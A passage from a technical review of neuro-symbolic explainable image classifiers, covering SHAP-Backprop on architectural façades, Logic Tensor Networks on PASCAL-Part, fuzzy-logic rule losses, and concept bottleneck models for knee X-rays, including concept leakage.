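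SHAP-Backprop hardly affected accuracy. With the linear per-image weight, the classifier labelled 191 photographs correctly (87.2 per cent), compared with 190 (86.8 per cent) without SHAP-Backprop.

### Agreement with the experts

Linear per-image weighting improved the average SHAP GED from 0.93 to 0.55. Both exponential versions made agreement worse, with scores of 1.16 for per-box weighting and 1.09 for per-image weighting.

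This contrast is hard to explain, because the two kinds of weight are almost the same for small misattributions. With $\lambda = 1$, a misattribution of 0.04 gives a linear weight of 1.040 and an exponential weight of 1.041. Even a misattribution of 0.5 gives 1.50 and 1.65. Two detectors with such similar losses should end up with similar scores. A very large $\lambda$ could explain the difference. At $\lambda = 50$, a misattribution of 0.04 gives a linear weight of 3 and an exponential weight of 7.4, so a few photographs might dominate the training. Otherwise chance is the more likely explanation, since training the same network twice from different random starting values also gives different results.

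Chance could easily produce a change of this size. Suppose the style score is a weighted sum of the element totals, and one of its 56 weights has the wrong sign. The attribution graph will usually contain a wrong link on façades where the detector finds the element, and the rule for undetected elements will usually add the same link on the rest. A single weight can therefore add almost 1 to the average SHAP GED, more than twice the improvement of 0.38. If that weight is close to zero, a slightly different training run may reverse its sign. EXPLANet's style network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but it also makes the same associations on many façades, so the 219 façades are far from independent tests.

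Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues give one score for each version, so the question remains open. Training each version roughly ten times would settle it, and with about a thousand photographs this would not take much computing time. For now, the improvement to 0.55 is promising, but it comes from only one version of the method, and the two exponential results give reason to doubt that it would recur.

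If the improvement recurs, it will show that training can bring the attributions closer to the table used in training. The classifier might still behave as before on unusual façades. Researchers can test this better on artificial scenes with a known false clue.

### The expert graph as a classifier

The expert graph alone identified the style of 120 out of 219 façades (54.79 per cent). Random guessing among four styles would get about 55 façades right, so the graph contains useful information, but its accuracy looks poor for a standard of comparison.

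Part of the reason is that the graph often cannot distinguish between styles. A façade with only rounded arches, portholes and lintelled doorways, for example, fits the Renaissance and the Baroque equally well. The graph also has no weights, so a Solomonic column and a rounded arch both have the same +1 in the table, even though the column is a much stronger sign of the Baroque. And the graph treats every detection as correct, whereas a trained style network can learn to discount an element that the detector often reports by mistake.

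EXPLANet also works from imperfect detections, and it classified 190 or 198 façades correctly. If the graph received the same detections, at least 70 of the graph's 99 errors come from how it combines the elements, not from failures to detect them.

A later experiment by some of the same researchers supports this. In *Greybox XAI*, Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues (2022) trained a logistic regression to predict a façade's style from human annotations, which recorded each element as present (1) or absent (0). A logistic regression computes a weighted sum of its inputs for each style and turns the sums into probabilities. It reached 97.65 per cent accuracy, so the presence or absence of the elements is enough to identify the style of nearly every façade, provided that each element has a suitable weight.

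The comparison with 54.79 per cent is not exact. Bennetot and colleagues describe MonuMAI as having about 1,500 images and 15 types of element, and *WikiChurches* (2021), which presents a larger collection of church photographs, gives the same numbers. The X-NeSyL experiments used 1,092 photographs and 14 types. But a gap of 43 points is too large to attribute to the choice of photographs.

The low accuracy comes from how little the graph specifies and does not show that the experts' links are wrong. The graph records which way each element points but not how strongly, and telling the styles apart turns out to depend mostly on those strengths. A classifier can therefore match every link in the graph and still weigh the evidence in a way that no art historian would.

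Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues also tried, without success, to replace the simple links with a richer ontology. Bennetot and colleagues looked at Logic Tensor Networks, which let a network learn from logical formulas as well as examples. They considered the published results promising but found no runnable example that covered the whole path from image to prediction, and left the idea for future work.

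### Full agreement without a penalty

Bennetot and colleagues built a system called Greybox XAI around their logistic regression. Like EXPLANet, it has two stages. First, a segmentation network assigns each pixel to an architectural element, such as a pointed arch, or to the background. The system then lists the elements that occur anywhere in the picture, regardless of how many pixels each one covers, and the logistic regression predicts the style from that list.

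The two stages train separately. The logistic regression learns only from people's annotations, so it cannot learn the detector's quirks as EXPLANet's style network can. A faint detector response to Gothic-looking stonework counts as an arch if it passes a confidence threshold and is otherwise discarded.

To check the classifier's reasons, Bennetot and colleagues drew a link wherever the logistic regression had a positive weight and compared the resulting graph with the expert graph. They didn't need Shapley values, because the weights of a logistic regression can be read directly. The graph edit distance was zero, so ordinary training on correct annotations, without SHAP-Backprop, was enough to reproduce every link.

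This result changes the interpretation of EXPLANet's average of 0.93. If a simple model learns the experts' links directly from people's annotations, the photographs probably do not contain misleading associations. EXPLANet's wrong links more likely come from detection errors, its more flexible style network, or the way the attribution graph treats elements whose totals lie between the detection threshold and the average. Using only ones and zeros as inputs removes the last problem, because a present element is never below the average and an absent one is never above it. Cleaner inputs may therefore improve agreement more than a penalty would.

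The weights that Bennetot and colleagues publish for the three shared elements show that they overstate their result when they conclude, from the distance of zero, that their model gives the same explanations art historians would have given.

| Element | Weight for Baroque | Weight for Renaissance |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded arch | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Lintelled doorway | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Porthole | 0.10 | 0.04 |

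All six weights are positive, so all six links agree with the expert graph. But the three elements together add 0.30 to the Baroque score and only 0.06 to the Renaissance score. Bennetot and colleagues point out that if the system detects only these elements, it predicts Baroque, even though the expert graph leaves the choice open. They suggest that a person check such cases.

Few elements count strongly in favour of the Renaissance in this model. The largest positive weight is 0.14, for the serliana, while an ogee arch has a weight of −0.38 and a Solomonic column −0.36. The triangular pediment, which the experts list as typical of the Renaissance, has no weight larger than 0.03 for any style, and Bennetot and colleagues call it almost useless for the prediction. The model thus relies more on evidence against the Renaissance than on evidence for it. That may work well for classifying these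 photographs, but an art historian explaining why a building is Renaissance would be unlikely to start with its lack of ogee arches. If the weight for rounded arches had been −0.01 instead of 0.01, the distance would have risen to 1, but the predictions would have stayed practically the same.

The complete system, starting from the photograph, scored 94.04 per cent. If both tests used the same photographs, mistakes in finding the elements lowered the score by about 3.6 points compared with using people's annotations. These mistakes also make the explanations less reliable. In one example, the segmentation network marked three types of element that the façade does not have, and the logistic regression predicted the wrong style from them. The explanation accurately describes how the second stage made its prediction, but it is false about the building. Bennetot and colleagues acknowledge that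 Greybox cannot explain why its first stage detects an element in a given place.

In another example, the network missed one type of element on a Gothic façade but still predicted Gothic from two others. Bennetot and colleagues call an explanation valid if an expert would give the same reasons, and complete if it contains enough distinctive ones. They admit that without an expert it is hard to say whether two elements were enough for a complete explanation.

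*Greybox XAI* also changes the comparison with ordinary networks. Its ResNet-101 reached 95.69 per cent, almost 11 points more than in the X-NeSyL experiments, and DeiT-B, a newer, transformer-based image classifier, reached 96.48 per cent. EXPLANet is listed at 90.40 per cent and the expert graph at 54.79 per cent. Both figures are identical to the earlier ones, so Bennetot and colleagues probably copied them rather than retraining EXPLANet on the larger set of photographs. Even so, EXPLANet's earlier lead over ResNet-101 now looks like the result of a weak baseline. The named elements seem to reduce accuracy somewhat, since Greybox is 1.7 points behind ResNet-101 and 2.4 behind DeiT-B.

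### Later uses

Later projects have reused the MonuMAI photographs more than the SHAP-Backprop training procedure. There seems to be no published replication of SHAP-Backprop, and the later projects that use MonuMAI mostly build on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP can score how well a photograph matches any phrase, so people don't need to draw boxes around arches.

*CLIP-QDA* (2023) describes each style with a list of phrases. The Gothic list includes "pointed arches" and "flying buttresses", both of which an art historian could check. The Baroque list includes "ornate" and "historical or aged appearance", but the second fits nearly every building in the collection. The Hispanic-Muslim list begins with "Mudejar style", which is itself the name of a style of Islamic-influenced Spanish architecture. An explanation based on this phrase sounds expert but comes close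 to repeating the answer. Most of the phrases have no counterpart in the art historians' graph, so the experts would have to write new links before anyone could compute a distance.

*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also uses the annotated elements, with 908 of the images and 15 concepts. It examines where in a picture such a model finds a concept. This addresses the step from pixels to elements, which SHAP GED does not check.

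The gaps in the evidence for SHAP-Backprop are common in this field. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, covers 273 studies that use symbols to explain or constrain neural networks. About a quarter of them add knowledge during training, as X-NeSyL does. Stan and colleagues found that evaluation methods vary widely and that few studies involve human subjects. They recommend reporting measures of faithfulness alongside accuracy, and they list loss weighting as a typical pitfall. A simple test of faithfulness for SHAP-Backprop would be to delete the trefoil arches from the element totals, before and after the correction, and check whether the Renaissance score depends on them less afterwards.

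## Everyday objects: an expert graph that does not separate the classes

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues also tried X-NeSyL on photographs of everyday objects, with much weaker results. In the façade graph, 11 of the 14 elements are typical of a single style, but in the graph for everyday objects, many parts belong to several objects, and some objects have exactly the same parts.

### A graph of shared parts

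The photographs come from PASCAL-Part, a public collection in which people have outlined objects and their parts. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues started from a version with merged labels, in which "upper arm" and "lower arm" had become "arm", and kept only photographs with one labelled object. That left 1,448 photographs, with 20 kinds of object and 44 kinds of part. The expert graph lists the parts of each object, for example:

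| Object | Parts in the graph |
|---|---|
| Car | licence plate, door, wheel, headlight, bodywork, mirror, window |
| Bus | licence plate, door, wheel, headlight, bodywork, mirror, window |
| Sheep | torso, tail, muzzle, neck, eye, horn, leg, ear, head |
| Cow | torso, tail, muzzle, neck, eye, horn, leg, ear, head |
| Cat | torso, tail, neck, eye, leg, ear, head |
| Sofa | sofa |

"Leg" appears in the part lists for people, birds, cats, dogs, sheep, horses and cows. All seven parts listed for cats are also listed for dogs, sheep, horses and cows, so the graph-only classifier from the façade experiment, which adds up the detections typical of each class, would produce a five-way tie for a cat.

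The expert graph lists the whole object as the only part of a sofa, boat, chair or dining table, and it lists a TV monitor's parts as a screen and the monitor itself. Five of the 44 parts are therefore whole objects. An explanation that a photograph shows a sofa because it contains a sofa agrees perfectly with the expert graph, but it only restates the classification.

### Accuracy and agreement

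The table below gives the results for this dataset. Detection scores are mean average precision (mAP), which ranges from 0 to 100 and is high when the detector finds most parts, places their boxes accurately and makes few false detections. All four SHAP-Backprop versions use Faster R-CNN.

| Classifier | Detection (mAP) | Accuracy | SHAP GED |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | – | 87.2% | – |
| EXPLANet with Faster R-CNN | 36.5 | 82.4% | 0.45 |
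| EXPLANet with RetinaNet | 39.3 | 80.3% | 0.59 |
| SHAP-Backprop, linear per image | 33.4 | 80.3% | 0.42 |
| SHAP-Backprop, linear per box | 33.0 | 79.7% | 0.65 |
| SHAP-Backprop, exponential per image | 34 | 82.7% | 0.56 |
| SHAP-Backprop, exponential per box | 32.0 | 81.0% | 0.55 |

ResNet-101, which doesn't name any parts, was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the better version of EXPLANet. If the test set was again a fifth of the photographs, that is about 14 photographs out of 290. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues think this is mainly because the photographs contain useful information that the part labels omit. RetinaNet detected parts better than Faster R-CNN but led to lower accuracy and worse agreement, whereas on the façades it had improved both. The researchers suggest that the shared labels or the detectors' different pretraining may explain this.

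SHAP-Backprop, which gives the detector's errors more weight where the attributions conflict with the graph, barely helped. Its best version improved SHAP GED from 0.45 to 0.42, while detection fell from 36.5 to 33.4. With one score per version, that improvement could easily be chance. Linear per-box weighting, which had improved SHAP GED from 0.93 to 0.69 on the façades, made it worse here.

Even without SHAP-Backprop, the score of 0.45 is better than the best façade score of 0.55, but this doesn't mean that the classifier's reasons were better. A classifier that links all seven vehicle parts to both cars and buses makes no wrong links, yet it may be unable to tell cars from buses. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues themselves conclude that the metric "fails to reflect reality" on this dataset.

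### Why a better detector would not be enough

A perfect detector would report 1 for each part an object has and 0 for each part it lacks. It would give a car and a bus the same list of seven ones and 37 zeros. A classifier that receives only this list must give both vehicles the same answer, so it is wrong about at least one of them. Sheep and cows also share a list, so the 20 objects have only 18 different lists. If all the objects were equally common, the best possible accuracy would be 90 per cent.

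Real photographs rarely show every part of an object, so a classifier can use which parts are visible to tell classes apart. It might learn, for example, that mirrors are visible more often on cars than on buses. But this difference reflects how people take photographs, and nothing in the expert graph supports it.

EXPLANet also records more than whether each part is present, because it adds up the detector's confidences for that part. A bus with ten visible windows can have a much higher total for "window" than a car with three. Counting windows is a sensible way to tell buses from cars, but the graph does not contain this reason either. If a car has unusually many visible windows and the classifier lowers its "car" score as a result, SHAP-Backprop treats this as an error, because the expert table has +1 for windows and cars.

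Shared labels can also hide real errors. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues describe a photograph of a person in which the detector detects a sheep's legs in the background. Legs are typical of people, so the attribution agrees with the graph, and SHAP-Backprop does not give the case extra weight.

They propose splitting "leg" into AnimalLeg and HumanLeg, or keeping a single kind of leg and using different relations for parts of animals and parts of people. They did not test either change. New labels would help with the sheep in the background, but new relations alone would not help EXPLANet, because its detector would still output "leg" and the classifier would receive the same 44 numbers.

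A program could relabel the legs automatically, since each photograph has only one labelled object, but the detector would then have to distinguish human legs from animal legs. The detector would be doing part of the classification, and the attributions do not explain the detector. Sheep and cows would both have AnimalLeg, so they would remain indistinguishable, as would cars and buses. Giving every object its own version of each part would separate all 20 objects, but the detector would have to learn 104 labels instead of 44 from the same photographs. "This is a bus because it has bus wheels" would also be a poor explanation. Adding visible differences to the graph, such as a sheep's wool or a bus's destination sign, would be more useful, but people would have to annotate them.

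### Turning the parts graph into rules

A parts graph can also supply rules that a network's predictions should obey. *Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image Interpretation* (Donadello, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2017) uses PASCAL-Part in this way, with 10,103 photographs, the same 20 objects and 39 parts. The system names the object or part in each box and decides whether the contents of one box are part of those of another.

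Fast R-CNN, a predecessor of Faster R-CNN, first gives each box a score for every label. A Logic Tensor Network takes these scores and the box's coordinates as input. It learns a function for each label, such as $\mathrm{Cat}(x)$, and one for the relation $\mathrm{partOf}(x,y)$. Each function returns a truth value between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The parts graph supplies rules such as "anything that is part of a cat is a tail, a muzzle or another cat part". Under other rules, a whole object is never part of another object, and if one thing is part of a second, the second is not part of the first.

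To calculate the truth value of a rule, Donadello and colleagues used Łukasiewicz logic, a form of fuzzy logic. For statements with truth values $a$ and $b$, it defines:

- not $a$: $1 - a$
- $a$ and $b$: $\max(0,\, a + b - 1)$
- $a$ or $b$: $\min(1,\, a + b)$
- if $a$, then $b$: $\min(1,\, 1 - a + b)$

A rule about all cats also needs a single value that combines the values for each cat. Taking the lowest value would let one tailless cat falsify "every cat has a tail", so Donadello and colleagues used a harmonic mean. If nine cats satisfy the rule fully and one has a value of 0.1, the minimum is 0.1 and the harmonic mean is 0.53. Training then adjusts the functions to make the labels and rules jointly as true as possible.

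### Two ways to satisfy a rule

Suppose the network gives a truth value of 0.9 to "this box is part of a cat" and 0.3 to "this box shows a cat part". The rule "if the first, then the second" has the truth value

$$\min(1,\; 1 - 0.9 + 0.3) = 0.4.$$

Training can raise this value by changing either statement.

| Change | Premise | Conclusion | Truth of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
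| Raise the conclusion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Lower the premise | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Change both equally | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

If the box shows a cat's ear in deep shadow, the right correction is to raise the truth value of the conclusion. Lowering the premise satisfies the rule just as well, but the network then treats the ear as not part of the cat and learns nothing about ears. Lowering the premise by 0.1 raises the rule's truth value exactly as much as raising the conclusion by 0.1. A label can decide between the two changes, because if an annotator has marked the box as part of the cat, lowering the premise also lowers the truth value of that label.

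Other versions of fuzzy logic have the same problem. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) notes that Logic Tensor Networks now use product logic by default, in which "and" means multiplication. "If $a$, then $b$" becomes $1 - a(1 - b)$, which is 0.37 in the example. Raising the conclusion by 0.1 adds 0.09 to this value, slightly more than the 0.07 gained by lowering the premise by the same amount. But if the premise starts at 0.1, raising the conclusion adds only 0.01, while lowering the premise still adds 0.07. Training therefore pushes an uncertain premise towards zero. *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) calls this implication bias and shows that it affects many systems based on fuzzy logic.

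### Results of the 2017 experiment

Donadello and colleagues trained one network on the labels alone and another on the labels and the rules. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect system. For indoor objects, the network with rules scored 0.800 at naming the contents of boxes, compared with 0.756 for Fast R-CNN. At finding part-of relations, it scored 0.598, compared with 0.172 for a simple method based on how much of one box lies inside the other. They report that it also beat the network without rules on both tasks.

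The improvement did not extend to animals or vehicles, where Fast R-CNN remained ahead by 0.05 and 0.037 respectively. If the lists of parts were responsible for the improvement, animals, which have long lists, should have benefited more than sofas, chairs and dining tables, which have no separate parts. The general rules, such as the rule that whole objects are never parts, may have mattered more.

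With half the training data for indoor objects, the network with rules scored 0.767 for objects and 0.623 for part-of relations. The part-of score was higher than with all the data. Rules may reduce the need for examples, but removing examples should not improve the result, so differences of a few hundredths may be chance. That may include the network's 0.044 advantage over Fast R-CNN.

To test the effect of bad labels, Donadello and colleagues gave random labels to 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the training boxes and reversed the part-of label for the same share of pairs. Both networks got worse, but the one with rules declined less, and its advantage grew with the number of errors. This is plausible because if someone labels a cat's tail as a wheel but correctly marks it as part of the cat, the rule conflicts with the wrong label. Labelling a car as a bus causes no such conflict, because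 the rules allow the same parts for both.

Manigrasso, Miro and colleagues (2021), in *Faster-LTN*, trained the detector and the logical part together. On PASCAL-Part, their system reached an mAP of 41.2, compared with 35.1 for Faster R-CNN. With half the data, the scores were 32.8 and 28.5. They did not run their system on PASCAL-Part without the rules. On a related dataset, where the only rule was that an object cannot belong to two classes, they attributed a similar improvement to the larger classifier in their system. The rules may therefore account for little of the improvement on PASCAL-Part too.

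### What later work found

Researchers still use rules as training losses. *NASP-T* (2025) applies the Łukasiewicz formula to aviation safety reports, with rules such as "an engine failure leads to an emergency landing". *Boosting zero-shot learning through neuro-symbolic integration* (2026) uses a Logic Tensor Network to classify images. But in tests on simpler tasks, networks often satisfied rules by lowering the premise's truth value.

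Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, removed all the labels for the digit 6 from a set of handwritten digits and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when upside down. In 99.6 per cent of cases, a Logic Tensor Network trained with this rule satisfied it by not calling an upside-down six a nine, but the network recognized only 7.8 per cent of the sixes. Its accuracy on all digits was 60.5 per cent, compared with 88.4 per cent for an ordinary network without the rule.

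Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a remedy in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, adding variables to the loss that record how the network satisfies each rule. But in Takemura and Inoue's test, this method did not recognize a single six. Takemura and Inoue's own method recognized 92.3 per cent of the sixes, and an older system called DeepStochLog recognized 97.7 per cent, so the failure isn't inevitable. The test is harsh because the rule is the only source of information about sixes, whereas Donadello and colleagues had labels for every kind of object and part.

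A rule that appears to hold may fail for slightly different images. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, trained digit classifiers with the rule that small changes to an image must not change the answer. When they used Łukasiewicz logic, an automated search found no violation for 92.3 per cent of the test images, but a formal verifier, which considers every permitted change, could not confirm the rule for any of the images it checked. In another task, the network had to recognize the visible faces of a die without reporting two opposite faces together. The verifier confirmed this rule for 5.9 per cent of images after Łukasiewicz training and 6.2 per cent after ordinary training.

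Flinkow and colleagues point to the flat part of the formula, where the premise is no higher than the conclusion. There the rule has a truth value of 1, and small changes do not affect it. Training then does nothing to build a safety margin, and a search that follows the same formula has nothing to guide it towards a violation. With their own logic, which has no such flat part, the verifier confirmed the rule for 46.0 per cent of the digits and 14.7 per cent of the dice.

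The loss can also mislead as a measure of success. An average truth value of 0.98 over 100 boxes can mean that every box breaks the rule slightly or that two boxes break it completely. In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) note that an earlier guarantee for a logic-based loss applied only when the loss was exactly zero, which practically never happens. Checking whether a network obeys a rule requires counting the violations on new images.

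### Checking reasons and enforcing rules

X-NeSyL compares the parts graph with the classifier's reasons, whereas a Logic Tensor Network uses the graph to restrict which predictions can occur together. A network can satisfy all the part rules and still recognize cats by the sofas they lie on, because the rules only cover which labels fit together. Conversely, EXPLANet might classify something as a car for good reasons while its detector reports a beak on the bonnet. A part rule would count the beak as a violation even if it had no effect on the classification.

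EXPLANet has to classify a vehicle from its parts, so identical part lists limit its accuracy. A Logic Tensor Network can still tell a car from a bus because it receives Fast R-CNN's scores for both classes directly. Neither method can use the graph to check that distinction. If someone swapped the labels "car" and "bus" throughout the training set, the network would learn the wrong names, but every part rule would remain as true as before and SHAP GED would not change.

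## Knee X-rays: a classifier that must predict clinical findings first

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis in a knee by looking for findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict these findings from an X-ray and then calculate the grade from the predicted findings alone. A radiologist can compare each predicted finding with the X-ray, correct any mistakes and see how the grade changes. EXPLANet, the façade classifier, has a related design that uses totals for architectural elements instead of clinical findings.

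### From X-ray to findings to grade

The X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have the disease or are at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, where each observation is one knee at one visit. The network had to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity. The grade normally runs from 0 to 4, but Koh and colleagues merged the two lowest grades, leaving a scale from 0 to 3.

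The concepts are ten findings, five each for the inner and outer sides of the knee. On each side, radiologists had graded the narrowing of the joint space, as well as bone spurs and sclerosis (hardened bone) on both the thighbone and the shinbone. Koh and colleagues left out eight rarer findings, such as cysts, because the networks had too few examples to learn from.

Apart from joint space narrowing, the radiologists graded these findings only in participants whose osteoarthritis reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues entered zeros for everyone else. A zero can therefore mean either that a radiologist judged the finding absent or that no radiologist graded it.

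An X-ray $x$ goes through two functions:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

The findings network $g$ turns the X-ray into ten numbers $\hat{c}$, one per finding. The grading network $f$ turns those ten numbers into a grade $\hat{y}$ and never receives the X-ray itself. Let $c_i$ and $y_i$ be the radiologists' findings and grade for X-ray $x_i$, and let $L_C$ and $L_Y$ measure the errors in the findings and the grade. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

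- Independent training minimizes $\sum_i L_C(g(x_i), c_i)$ for the findings network and $\sum_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i)$ for the grading network, which learns from the radiologists' findings.
- Sequential training produces the same findings network, but then minimizes $\sum_i L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i)$, so the grading network learns from predicted findings.
- Joint training minimizes $\sum_i \bigl[L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + \lambda L_C(g(x_i), c_i)\bigr]$ for both networks together. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the findings matter compared with the grade.

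With $\lambda = 0$, joint training does not use the findings and produces an ordinary network. The table compares the errors and includes a second experiment, in which networks identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The knee error is the root mean square error, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight.

| Training | Error in knee grade (scale 0–3) | Birds misidentified |
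|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Predicting the findings first did not make the knee grades less accurate, and the sequentially trained model needed only a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. Knees are a favourable case because radiologists use these findings to assign the grade. The bird attributes leave out more of what distinguishes the species, and on birds all three bottleneck models made more mistakes than the ordinary network.

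The bottleneck also gave some protection against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then changed the pairings for the test. The bottleneck models still misidentified 48 to 50 per cent of the birds, but the ordinary network misidentified 62.7 per cent. Several species share each attribute, so a network learning "black wing" trains on examples with many different backgrounds.

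### Checking the findings and their weights

A supervisor can compare the predicted findings with a radiologist's reading of the same X-ray, and check each finding's effect on the grade against medical knowledge. The bottleneck models' error per finding was about 0.53 standard deviations. When Koh and colleagues used a linear formula to predict the findings from an ordinary network's activations, the error was 0.68.

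An expert graph for this task would contain statements such as (bone spur, is a sign of, osteoarthritis). Koh and colleagues used a grading network with three layers, in which the effect of one finding can depend on the others. To measure that effect, a researcher has to change the finding and recalculate the grade, or compute Shapley values. If the network were a weighted sum, the researcher could instead compare the signs of its weights with the graph, as Bennetot and colleagues did for façades.

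Linking the outputs to an existing medical ontology requires an identifier for each finding. *Ontology-Based Concept Distillation for Radiology Report Retrieval and Labeling* (2025) obtains identifiers from the text of chest X-ray reports. One program marks the findings in a report as present, absent or uncertain. Another matches each phrase to the most similar entry in SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary. The relations in SNOMED CT connect the finding to other medical terms. Negation needs care because a crude version of this method can reduce "No consolidations in the lung" to "lung".

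Experts also disagree about which entries belong to a concept. In *CUICurate* (2026), two clinicians independently reviewed candidate entries from the Unified Medical Language System, which combines many medical vocabularies. Their agreement ranged from 73.7 to 94.5 per cent. Even a perfect match establishes only what an output is meant to represent, not what the findings network responds to.

### Correcting a finding

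If the findings network mistakes a blemish on the image for a bone spur, a radiologist can correct the predicted value, and the grading network then recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the radiologists' stored labels. Correcting two findings per X-ray reduced the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

The effect of correcting the findings depended on the training method. With all ten corrected, independent training gave the lowest error, which makes sense because its grading network had learned from true findings. A jointly trained model with $\lambda = 0.01$ got slightly worse when it received the true findings. Its ten numbers no longer closely matched the findings they were named after, so its grading network could not use the true values properly.

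In practice, the corrections would come from people who may be mistaken or may not bother. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each. The images showed either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, and the concept bottleneck model that assisted the clinicians diagnosed 70 per cent of them correctly. Seven clinicians changed concept values, making 93 changes, 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues concluded from this study and another with blackjack players that the concepts brought people's decisions closer to the model's without a significant gain in accuracy. All the clinicians could make corrections, so we can't tell from this study how they would have done without that option.

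A larger study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), found a benefit under some conditions. It recruited 705 people and required no special expertise. When the task was to distinguish two species of sparrow, 73 per cent of answers were correct without help, 79 per cent with only the model's answer, and 83 per cent with concepts that people could correct. The last two figures do not differ significantly. About a third of the people who could make corrections never did. Excluding them raises the 83 per cent to 86, which is significantly better than 79, but people who choose to make corrections may be more careful anyway. When the task was to spot fraudulent emails, using vaguer concepts such as "time pressure", the corrections brought no improvement over the model's answer alone.

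### Leakage

A concept score is usually a number such as 0.73, and it can carry information about the class that is unrelated to the concept, which is called leakage. Suppose that any score above 0.5 means "bone spur present", and that an X-ray machine at one hospital produces slightly blurred images, so real bone spurs score about 0.73 there and about 0.95 elsewhere. If that hospital treats the most severe cases, the grading network can learn to associate 0.73 with a high grade. The explanation would still list "bone spur" as the reason, and the patient would in fact have one.

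Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with concepts that should have been useless. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the training and test images, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". Odd and even digits were equally common, so someone guessing from the correct concept values alone would be right half the time.

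Mahinpei and colleagues first trained a concept network without any information about which digits were odd. They then trained a second network to predict whether a digit was odd or even from the two concept scores, and it was right 69 per cent of the time.

The scores helped because they varied with the shape of the digit even though the right answer was always "no". They roughly followed the direction in which the images differ most, with correlations of −0.72 and −0.67. A digit's exact position along that direction is enough to predict odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy. Training did not reward the concept network for passing on information about the class, but its scores still contained some.

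This undermines the comparison with an expert graph, because a large weight on "bone spur" may partly reflect information that leaked into the score rather than agreement with the experts. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a score for "increased tremors" that predicts Parkinson's disease well. That would not show that tremors and the disease occur together in the data.

Leakage may also have contributed to the knee results. The error was 0.418 with sequential training, which lets the grading network learn from any extra information in the predicted findings, and 0.435 with independent training, which does not. But a network trained on predictions can also learn to rely less on findings that are predicted poorly, and the error with independent training varied by about 0.02 between runs, so these figures are not enough to tell whether leakage lowered the error.

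### Rounding, spare outputs and tests for leakage

Rounding every score to yes or no removes the difference between 0.73 and 0.95. In the experiment with fours and fives, every digit would get the same two answers, and accuracy would fall to 50 per cent, as it should when the concepts are useless. But when the concepts are informative, rounding discards useful information.

Mahinpei and colleagues measured the difference on images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. They made up meaningless yes/no concepts, each by splitting the space of possible images in two at random. They predicted whether each digit was odd or even from either the true yes/no values or a concept network's scores.

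| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes/no values | Accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

With 100 meaningless concepts, the yes/no values were 14 points less accurate than the scores but still reached 78 per cent, because many arbitrary answers together contain a good deal of information about an image. Rounding the scores to yes or no therefore reduces leakage but does not guarantee that a long list of concepts provides good reasons.

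Another proposal is to add unnamed outputs, so that they, rather than the concept scores, can carry information missing from the list of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on artificial data with three independent yes/no concepts, where the class was "yes" if at least two of them were. Any two concepts determine the class when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise, both classes are equally likely, so the best possible accuracy from two concepts alone is 75 per cent. A jointly trained model with outputs for only two concepts exceeded 90 per cent, so its scores must have contained information about the third.

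Adding an unnamed output helped only slightly. The model still predicted the class well, but the new output did not consistently represent the missing concept across training runs, and both named outputs still carried information about it. Each named output predicted it with a score of about 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, down from about 0.75 without the unnamed output.

Researchers have also developed measures of leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as

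$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c),$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the class $y$, in bits. The formula gives the reduction in uncertainty when someone who already knows the yes/no concepts $c$ also learns the scores $\hat{c}$. In the experiment with fours and fives, the true concepts leave exactly 1 bit of uncertainty. An accuracy of 69 per cent means that the scores remove at least 0.11 bits, all of it leakage.

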